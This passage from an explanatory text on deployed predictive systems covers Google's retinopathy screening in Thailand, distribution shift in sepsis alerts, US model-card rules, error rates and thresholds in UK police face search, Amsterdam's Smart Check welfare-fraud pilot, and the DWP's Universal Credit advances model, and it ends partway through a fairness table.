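### Retinopathy screening in Thailand

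Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had a different problem, which began before the classifier produced a score. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Nurses in Thai clinics screen for it by photographing the back of the eye and sending the picture to a specialist, and patients may wait weeks for a result. Google's system could give a result in minutes, and it had performed about as well as specialists in tests on stored photographs.

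*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes the system's use in 11 clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 percent, as too poor to grade. Google had set a high standard for image quality because a patient wrongly told they were free of the disease could lose their sight. But most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken for photography. In a bright room the pupil stays small, so the picture comes out dim.

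Under the study's rules, a patient whose image the system could not grade had to see an eye specialist, even if the nurse could read the image and saw nothing wrong. For some patients this meant a long journey and time off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected unnecessary referrals. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the clinics had to upload each photograph before the system could process it. Google later changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed each rejected image and the patient's records before deciding whether to refer the patient.

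A test that leaves out rejected images doesn't measure any of this. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have disease that threatens their sight. The system rejects the images of 200 people, 20 of whom have the disease. Among the other 800, it flags 90 percent of those with the disease and 5 percent of those without it, which means 72 people are flagged correctly and 36 wrongly. The developer can report that the system finds 90 percent of cases and that two-thirds of its flags are right.

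If the clinic does nothing about the 200 people whose images were rejected, it finds 72 of the 100 people with the disease. If it refers them all, it finds 92, but it also refers 216 healthy people instead of 36. The share of referred patients who have the disease falls from 67 to 30 percent. This assumes that people with rejected images are no more likely than others to have the disease. Cataracts make the retina harder to photograph and are more common in older people and people with diabetes, so the real result could easily be worse.

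Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites, in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022). Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91 percent, compared with 85 percent for the specialists who also read the images, and both had a false positive rate of about 5 percent. The classifier could therefore read usable photographs accurately outside the laboratory, but the sites still referred almost a third of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor vision as well as signs of disease. A patient deciding whether to take a morning off work for screening would want to know the referral rate as well as the accuracy.

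### Kinds of distribution shift

The sepsis and retinopathy results show several ways that the cases a system is used on can differ from the cases it was tested on. Statisticians describe these differences in terms of the inputs, *x*, and the outcome, *y*.

| What changes | Example | How it shows up in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, P(*x*) | Nurses take photographs in brighter rooms | More rejected images or unusual scores, visible before anyone knows the outcomes |
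| Base rate, P(*y*) | A hospital opens a cancer ward, where sepsis is more common | A different number of flags, and a different share of them correct |
| Relation between inputs and outcome, P(*y* given *x*) | A new virus causes fever and low oxygen without bacterial sepsis | Worse calibration and error rates, visible only once outcomes are known |
| Recording practice | A laboratory starts returning blood counts sooner, or a hospital changes its billing codes | A sudden change in missing values or recorded cases, on a date when patients' health did not change |

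In the simplest kind of base-rate shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but the inputs for people with the disease follow the same pattern as before, as do the inputs for people without it. The positive predictive value then changes, but the false positive rate does not. The difference between Michigan and MetroHealth was more complicated because the false positive rate changed too. If only the mix of inputs changes, a model that gave the right risk for each kind of patient will still do so, but its overall error rates can change because the new mix may include more patients who are hard to classify.

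Real hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. According to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the original Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Both the base rate and the inputs shifted, and a hospital would need to compare similar patients across sites to separate the two effects.

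No single measure detects every kind of shift. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the original model separated septic from non-septic patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, but the number of alerts differed greatly. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the extra work for its nurses, while one that tracked only the number of alerts might have concluded that the model had stopped working.

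Passing one external validation doesn't guarantee that a model will pass the next, so a hospital needs to keep checking the model after it starts using it. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week for almost six months and detected no decline, which is reassuring only for that period. Their hospitals ran the model silently, recording scores without showing them to staff. Silent testing gives the least distorted results because nobody acts on the scores.

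Once staff see the alerts, the alerts can change the outcomes that the hospital uses to check them. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to do both, it may be recorded as a correct prediction. If a useful alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, it will look like a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new model went live, which suggests that few false alarms were recorded as correct predictions. They could not test both models silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

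Monitoring should also track each group separately, because a shift can create a disparity that did not appear in testing or reverse one that did. This happened when Amsterdam piloted a model for detecting welfare fraud.

### What developers must disclose in the United States

Since January 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, calls the requirement an AI "model card". The attributes include the tool's developer and funder, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, performance, monitoring plan and any external validation. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) notes that the attributes also covered fairness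 testing, and that developers had to manage each tool's risks.

These requirements are about to end. ONC first proposed to abolish 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and to remove the model-card rules from another, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, published in October 2026, abolishes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes the model-card rules. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a physician's commentary, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026.

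ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. This is a good answer to ONC's first reason, because a committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert has more time to read a page about validation than a doctor on a night shift does.

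The cards would not necessarily have prevented the problems with the original Epic model. Epic already had a fact sheet, and a card that repeated the fact sheet's AUC would have been just as misleading in Michigan. The attribute on external validation could have been more useful, because a blank entry would have shown hospitals that nobody independent had checked the model. From 28 December, hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it in their contracts. They will also have to do their own monitoring, which a large university hospital can manage more easily than a small rural one.

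The FDA regulates AI tools that count as medical devices. The labelling of these devices has to explain what they are for and how to use them safely, and for prescription devices it is written mainly for clinicians. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA recommended that the labelling of AI devices describe their performance, including for relevant subgroups, and offered a model card as one possible format. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision-support tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's device review. ONC is therefore relying partly on the FDA for the safety of tools that the FDA does not review.

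Neither system was designed to inform patients. In a letter about ONC's proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label. Shoppers can read a nutrition label before they eat, but the source attributes went to the hospitals and clinicians using the software. Epic makes available to its customers the full details of its revised sepsis model, and Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees for the company's AUCs. A patient in Michigan would have no obvious way to learn that a sepsis alert had prompted her blood test, or that 87 percent of such alerts were false at the threshold the researchers tested.

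Patients may learn more when a public body keeps records of how a system performs. Medicare, the federal health-insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the share approved rose to 84 percent after clinicians' review, according to records described by Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Some of these may not have been AI errors, since a cautious system might pass doubtful requests to a person on purpose. The figures would still be useful to a patient waiting for a decision, but the records became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them.

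## The UK police face search and its hidden error rates

In Britain, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their national face search was more likely to suggest the wrong person when they were looking for someone who was female, Black, or aged 40 or under. The police raised the search's match threshold to reduce the bias, but lowered it again a month later because they were getting fewer leads. The public did not learn of the bias until December 2025.

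### How a search works

Police forces across the UK share an intelligence system called the Police National Database. It holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take when they detain someone. Officers have been able to search these images by face since 2013. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system.

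An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which might come from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. Software from Cognitec compares it with the custody images, gives each one a similarity score, and returns a candidate list with the most similar faces first. A trained operator looks through the list, and if one face seems to match, an investigating officer reviews it too. This process is called retrospective facial recognition, and it is separate from live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist.

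The police can change the maximum length of the list and the minimum score for appearing on it. Scores have meaning only for the software that produced them, so a threshold of 0.8 may be strict in one product and lax in another. A score of 0.8 also does not mean there is an 80 percent chance that two pictures show the same person.

Sometimes the person in the probe image isn't in the database, and the only correct result is an empty list. Without a threshold, the software would always return the closest lookalikes. Testers therefore measure two rates. Among searches for people who are in the database, the true positive identification rate is the share that return the right person. Among searches for people who are not in the database, the false positive identification rate is the share that return anyone at all. Both rates count searches, so a false positive identification rate of 10 percent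 does not mean that the software wrongly picks out 10 percent of the people in the database.

### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers had 3,914 pictures of 401 volunteers, most of whom came from acting and extras agencies and some of whom were teenage police cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, smartphone photographs and selfies. The testers put one portrait of each volunteer into a database with about 180,000 real custody images from London, known as fillers, which were divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men.

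They first searched for the volunteers using the 3,513 remaining pictures. With no threshold, the right face came first in 3,510 of these searches, or 99.9 percent. It came second in two others, and the software could not process the last picture. They then ran all 3,914 pictures with the volunteer's own portrait left out of the database, so that every face returned would be wrong. The results depended heavily on the threshold.

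| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

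At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else about one time in ten. The rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent, so a breakdown by ethnicity alone would have hidden the difference between women and men, as it would have in *Gender Shades*. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2 percent) than for those over 41 (0.1 percent).

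At a threshold of 0.9, the false positives disappeared, but the software missed more of the people in the database. It returned 97.9 percent of Asian volunteers, 91.3 percent of white volunteers and 86.9 percent of Black volunteers. A missed match benefits a guilty person at the expense of the victim. Police also use the search to identify missing and dead people, and a missed match would harm their families too.

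The 9.9 percent rate for Black women is based on 60 people. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 15 percent, which is still far above the rate for white people. The ratio between the groups is much less certain. White women had a rate of 0.1 percent, with a standard error just as large, so the widely quoted claim that errors were almost 100 times as common for Black women could be much too high or much too low. The software made no errors at 0.9, but 60 people are too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent.

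The volunteers' photographs were also better than most images from crimes. Their faces were in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory cautions that scores change with picture quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold. In Scotland, reviewers found that many images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face searches. Only 2 percent of searches there produced a potential match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches*.

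The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, so it contains many more potential lookalikes. If every image had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.04 percent against 180,000 images would become about 4 percent against 19 million. The real increase is probably smaller, because some probe images produce far more false matches than others. Still, the police cannot assume that the rates in the table apply to their own searches.

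### The person a false match harms

When a fraud classifier wrongly flags an honest applicant, the person it assessed is also the person harmed. In a face search, these are two different people. If the software returns the wrong face, the unknown person in the CCTV picture isn't harmed and may even escape attention, but the person whose custody photograph appeared on the list could become a suspect in a crime she had nothing to do with.

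The table, however, sorts the rates by the group of the person in the probe image. We can still partly infer from them who is at risk, because most of the wrong faces belong to the same group as the probe. For example, if police search for a Black woman who isn't in the database, the people put at risk are mainly Black women who are in it.

The number of people at risk in each group also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would come top of the list in searches for people not in the database, assuming the probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales.

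| | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

Setting a threshold more than doubled Black women's share of the wrong top candidates, but it made each Black woman less likely to be one. Without a threshold, every such search would return someone, and a Black woman would be the top candidate in about 40 of every 1,000 searches. At a threshold of 0.7, only 130 of every 1,000 would return anyone, and a Black woman would be the top candidate in about 12. For white men the number would fall much further, from about 470 to 38. A higher threshold can therefore reduce the harm to every group while making the remaining harm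 less equal. The shares would differ in the real database, which is unlikely to contain equal numbers of each group, as the test database did.

A person in the database cannot work out from these figures how likely she is to appear on a list by mistake. As a rough illustration, if a third of the 300,000 searches in a year each returned one wrong person, there would be 100,000 mistaken listings, or one for every 190 images. The risk in any single search is tiny, but it adds up because the police search the whole database each time.

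*Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide for the public, describes the database as a library of custody photos of "known people". A person may be "known" only because police once detained her, even if she was never convicted of anything.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

In 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policing across the UK, ordered forces to use a higher threshold after an earlier National Physical Laboratory review revealed the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month. Wilding and Boffey revealed these events in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian based on documents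 they obtained.

The council recorded that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender, but had also significantly damaged "operational effectiveness". Forces said that a tactic that had once worked well now gave results "of limited benefit". This argument is serious because a search that misses a rapist who is in the database can leave other people in danger, while a wrong face on a list may take up only a minute of an operator's time.

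But the fall from 56 to 14 percent does not show how many useful leads the police lost. Suppose the higher threshold had worked in practice as 0.9 did in the laboratory, returning 92 percent of the people who were in the database and nobody else. Since 14 percent of searches returned a "potential match", about 15 percent of all searches would have been for people in the database. At the lower threshold, those searches would have accounted for 15 of the 56 percentage points. The other 41 points, nearly three-quarters of the searches with a "potential match", would have been searches that returned only the wrong people.

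The police probably lost more good leads than this calculation implies. A blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score than a clear one, so a high threshold removes more correct matches in practice than in the laboratory. The NPCC could have estimated the loss by sampling the searches that returned someone only at the lower threshold and checking how many of those leads investigators later confirmed. Without such a check, the number of potential matches is a poor measure of effectiveness, because false matches increase it too.

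There were also intermediate settings. In the test, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.8 returned the right person in another 1.6 percent of searches for people in the database, but it raised the false positive identification rate more than tenfold. How many mistaken listings to accept for one additional correct match is a policy decision that cannot be settled by testing. Police forces made it on behalf of the people in the database, who did not know it was being made. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

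### What the public was told

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, together with its own summary. In the summary, it wrote that at the setting police used, the software would return a person who was in the database in "over 99%" of searches. The Home Office gave no figure for the software's errors. It wrote only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include "some demographic groups" in its results, without naming the groups.

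The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using, but comparing the two documents narrows it down. Of the five thresholds in the laboratory's results, only 0.8 and the two lower ones returned the right person in 99 percent of searches or more, while 0.85 and 0.9 did so in fewer than 98 percent. The police were therefore probably using a threshold of about 0.8 or less, or none at all. In the test, that meant a false positive identification rate of at least 9.9 percent for Black women.

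The "limited set of circumstances" may have referred to searches for people who are not in the database. Such searches might not be rare, since an officer looking for an unknown suspect cannot know whether the police have ever photographed that person. The Home Office could have written, "In tests at a threshold of 0.8, when we searched for a Black woman who was not in the database, the system suggested somebody else about 10 times in 100. For a white person, it did so less than once in 1,000."

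To its credit, the Home Office released the full report, so anyone willing to read 18 technical pages could check the summary against it. But in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said that even the ICO, the data-protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before. She said it was disappointed that nobody had mentioned the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She called the bias "historical", although the police were still using the software. The ICO's guidance asks organisations to explain the accuracy of their systems to the people affected, but the ICO had not received that information itself.

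### Whether human review corrects the errors

The Home Office's main defence is that people, not the algorithm, make the decisions. An operator and an investigating officer both look at a match, and police must treat it as intelligence and find other evidence before they act. If reviewers reject every wrong face, the false positive identification rate measures extra work for the police rather than harm to the public.

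The laboratory did not test this, because it left the reviewers' decisions out of its evaluation. Even good reviewers would not necessarily remove the disparity. Suppose they rejected 90 percent of wrong faces, whatever the person's ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.8, 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would return a wrong face about 99 times, and the reviewers would miss about 10 of those. For white people, 1,000 such searches would return a wrong face less than once, even before review. Review would reduce errors by the same proportion for both groups, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

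A reviewer's task is also difficult because the software has searched a vast number of faces for the ones most like the probe. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Selection and intensive training can evidently help, but routine use of the software may not.

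People may also accept a computer's suggestion too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to look into the face search, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, they found that some officers had relied too heavily on potential matches without enough checks. The inspectors did not conclude that this was the norm, but their finding contradicts a claim the Home Office had relied on, that officers *always* look for other evidence.

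The inspectors also found that police did not always record their searches. This makes it less reassuring that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database. Without a record that a face search had made someone a suspect, nobody could later attribute a wrongful arrest to the search. A count of arrests also excludes people whom the police questioned and let go. Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police's live cameras misidentified, was not arrested, but he told reporters that officers had detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

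Some forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Any false match to a person in those photographs came from a search that should not have included that person.

In the year to 31 March 2026, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match, leaving more than 215,000 sets of results to review. That rate is well above the 56 percent recorded before the threshold went up in 2024. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because some forces also use face-search software from other companies. Even so, 74 percent is hard to reconcile with a return to the stricter setting. In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to close no investigation before trying one, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

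### NIST's tests and the replacement algorithm

Large differences between groups are common in face recognition, though not inevitable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests algorithms submitted by companies around the world. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's results for 189 of them. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, but some accurate database-search algorithms showed no detectable difference.

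Algorithms have become much more accurate since then, but the gaps remain. In March 2025, the best system's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to figures from the Federation of American Scientists quoted by CaraComp. These are two extreme groups, and the ratio alone doesn't give the error rate for either. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher one would be about one in 2,800. That rate might be acceptable for unlocking a phone, which compares one face with one owner, but a police search makes millions of comparisons.

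The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested it too. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the second test says Idemia's algorithm can achieve high accuracy at settings where there is "no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had gone further, describing the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

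The second claim goes further than the first. In its report on Cognitec's software, the laboratory counted a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software returned a wrong person in 1.2 percent of searches for Black women and in none for white people, and the laboratory judged the differences at that setting not statistically significant. The replacement may well be much better, but finding no significant difference among a few hundred volunteers does not prove that it has no bias.

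The fairness of the replacement service will also depend on the settings police choose. The Home Office plans to monitor the service in use and says police can consider changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy". Forces could therefore ask for a lower threshold again if the service returned too few leads. The Home Office originally expected the service to start in 2026, but now says forces can begin to roll it out in 2027.

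### Audits and the promised law

The ICO has been auditing individual forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) covers Leicestershire Police's retrospective searches and Essex Police, which had paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems. The ICO told all forces to test routinely for bias. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, a further report in August found mixed compliance across the forces the ICO had audited.

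A single force would struggle to repeat the laboratory's test, which needed hundreds of volunteers and still included only 60 Black women. It could more easily record, for each search, whether the operator accepted a candidate, whether other evidence later confirmed the match, and the ethnicity, age and gender of the person listed. Over time, these records would show how often the matches operators accepted were correct in each demographic group. This approach would not identify people the search had missed, and it would depend on the record-keeping that inspectors found lacking.

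On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law on police use of facial recognition. It would create an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology if it broke the rules. It would also require independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. A further rule would limit use to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. That rule makes sense for live cameras but has little bearing on searches of stored photographs.

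In its announcement, the Home Office did not promise that police would publish their thresholds or error rates, or tell suspects that a face search had identified them. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether each use of the technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have adequate resources. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the bill in Parliament. For now, a woman questioned by police after a false match has no evident way to learn her photograph's score, the threshold it passed, or how many other faces were on the list.

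## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and its live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a classifier that selected welfare applications for investigation. City staff had already tested it for bias, corrected it and tested it again. In the pilot, it flagged more applicants than they wanted and was biased against different groups than in the first tests. Amsterdam's officials then abandoned the classifier, unlike the British police chiefs, who went back to a biased setting because they wanted more leads.

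Outsiders can follow the project closely because the city gave code, documents and several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and its partners MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics.

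### The model and its training data

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases by having Smart Check take over the first screening.

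Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. An applicant could in principle learn from the formula exactly why she had been flagged, but not whether the flag was right. The designers could read every term in the formula and still did not foresee how the model would behave in use.

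The model's training data came from 3,400 past investigations. These records had the same weakness as the arrest records in the COMPAS dispute, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate and staff had judged the results. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation. The sample was also unrepresentative, since more than half of the cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

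### The error the city chose to equalise

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model, and they do not all point the same way.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
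| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city decided to equalise the false positive share because officials reasoned that unnecessary investigations harm people and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, but officials thought this measure had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups.

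Their measure can hide a difference between groups, because its denominator includes people whose applications did need investigating. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 of the 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and that 400 applications in the first group and 600 in the second deserve investigation. The groups are equal by this measure, but the model has wrongly flagged 100 of the 600 blameless people in the first group (17 percent) and 100 of the 400 in the second (25 percent). The difference shrinks when few applications deserve investigation, since almost everyone is then blameless. The percentages in the table imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating, so the choice of denominator mattered a good deal in those data.

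### Before and after the correction

In the first realistic test of the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and among the other cases they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and the label. They also measured the bias of the caseworkers whom the model was supposed to replace, which developers rarely do.

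| | Nationality: more often wrongly flagged | Sex: more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In testing, the corrected model also seemed about 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown, as one would expect when fairness measures conflict. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave other groups, or combinations of groups, worse off. The correction did so for at least one group, widening the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be flagged by mistake, and other applicants. The city had not checked for this, and Lighthouse Reports found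 the problem later.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it mostly increased them. Its flags were about as likely to be justified as the caseworkers' had been. The disparities by nationality and sex reversed.

Accounts differ on how the city ran the pilot, which affects how good its comparison of the model with caseworkers was. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city was comparing the model with the caseworkers' past record on other applicants.

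The threshold is a plausible explanation for the excess of flags. If exactly half the cases in a training set are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1, slightly better than the average of 1 to 1. If only 7 percent of live applications are worth investigating, the average odds are about 0.075 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to 0.096 to 1, a chance of 9 percent. To flag only applications with a real chance of 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This explanation assumes that only the base rate changed, and it does not explain why the trial on the 2021–22 applications had not exposed the problem.

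A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the new disparities, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain. The correction may not have carried over to the pilot, because its weights balanced the nationalities among applicants whom caseworkers had found suspicious enough to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. The disparities could also have come from the staff who checked the flags. If they cleared women more readily than men, more of the flagged women would have counted as the model's mistakes.

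Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 7 percent less likely to about 60 percent more likely. I would not conclude from the pilot that the model had become biased against women. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, made the more careful claim that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

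Despite these weaknesses, the pilot showed how many ordinary applicants the model would send to investigators and whether the correction would still work for them. The training data could not show this because it came from old investigations of people who had already aroused suspicion.

### Why the city stopped, and who had objected

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning's team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

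The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the idea from the start. After city staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021, the council persuaded them to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 it asked them to abandon the experiment altogether. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a later account of the project, rightly described the council's input as valuable, although the council's main advice was to stop the experiment.

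The council's argument about proportionality did not depend on which groups the model treated worse, so reweighting could not have answered it. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. But a model that flags more people without finding a larger share of errors does little to address the concern that people are already checked too much.

After ending the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times.

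### The British model for benefit advances

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a fraud classifier on far more people, and for much longer, than Amsterdam did in its pilot. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months. The DWP's response included a classifier that scores requests and sends the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them.

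According to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, the DWP refused many freedom-of-information requests before the auditors confirmed in July 2022 that the model existed. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, eventually obtained an 11-page fairness analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the DWP had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP had blacked out which age groups did worse, how nationalities differed, and whether the model picked out disabled people more or less often than others. Officials said the redactions were to stop people gaming the system.

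Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the DWP for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and that the DWP promised to publish its analysis. The DWP published the results in July 2025 in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). They cover requests from April 2024 to March 2025, and each figure is a ratio to a comparison group.

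| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
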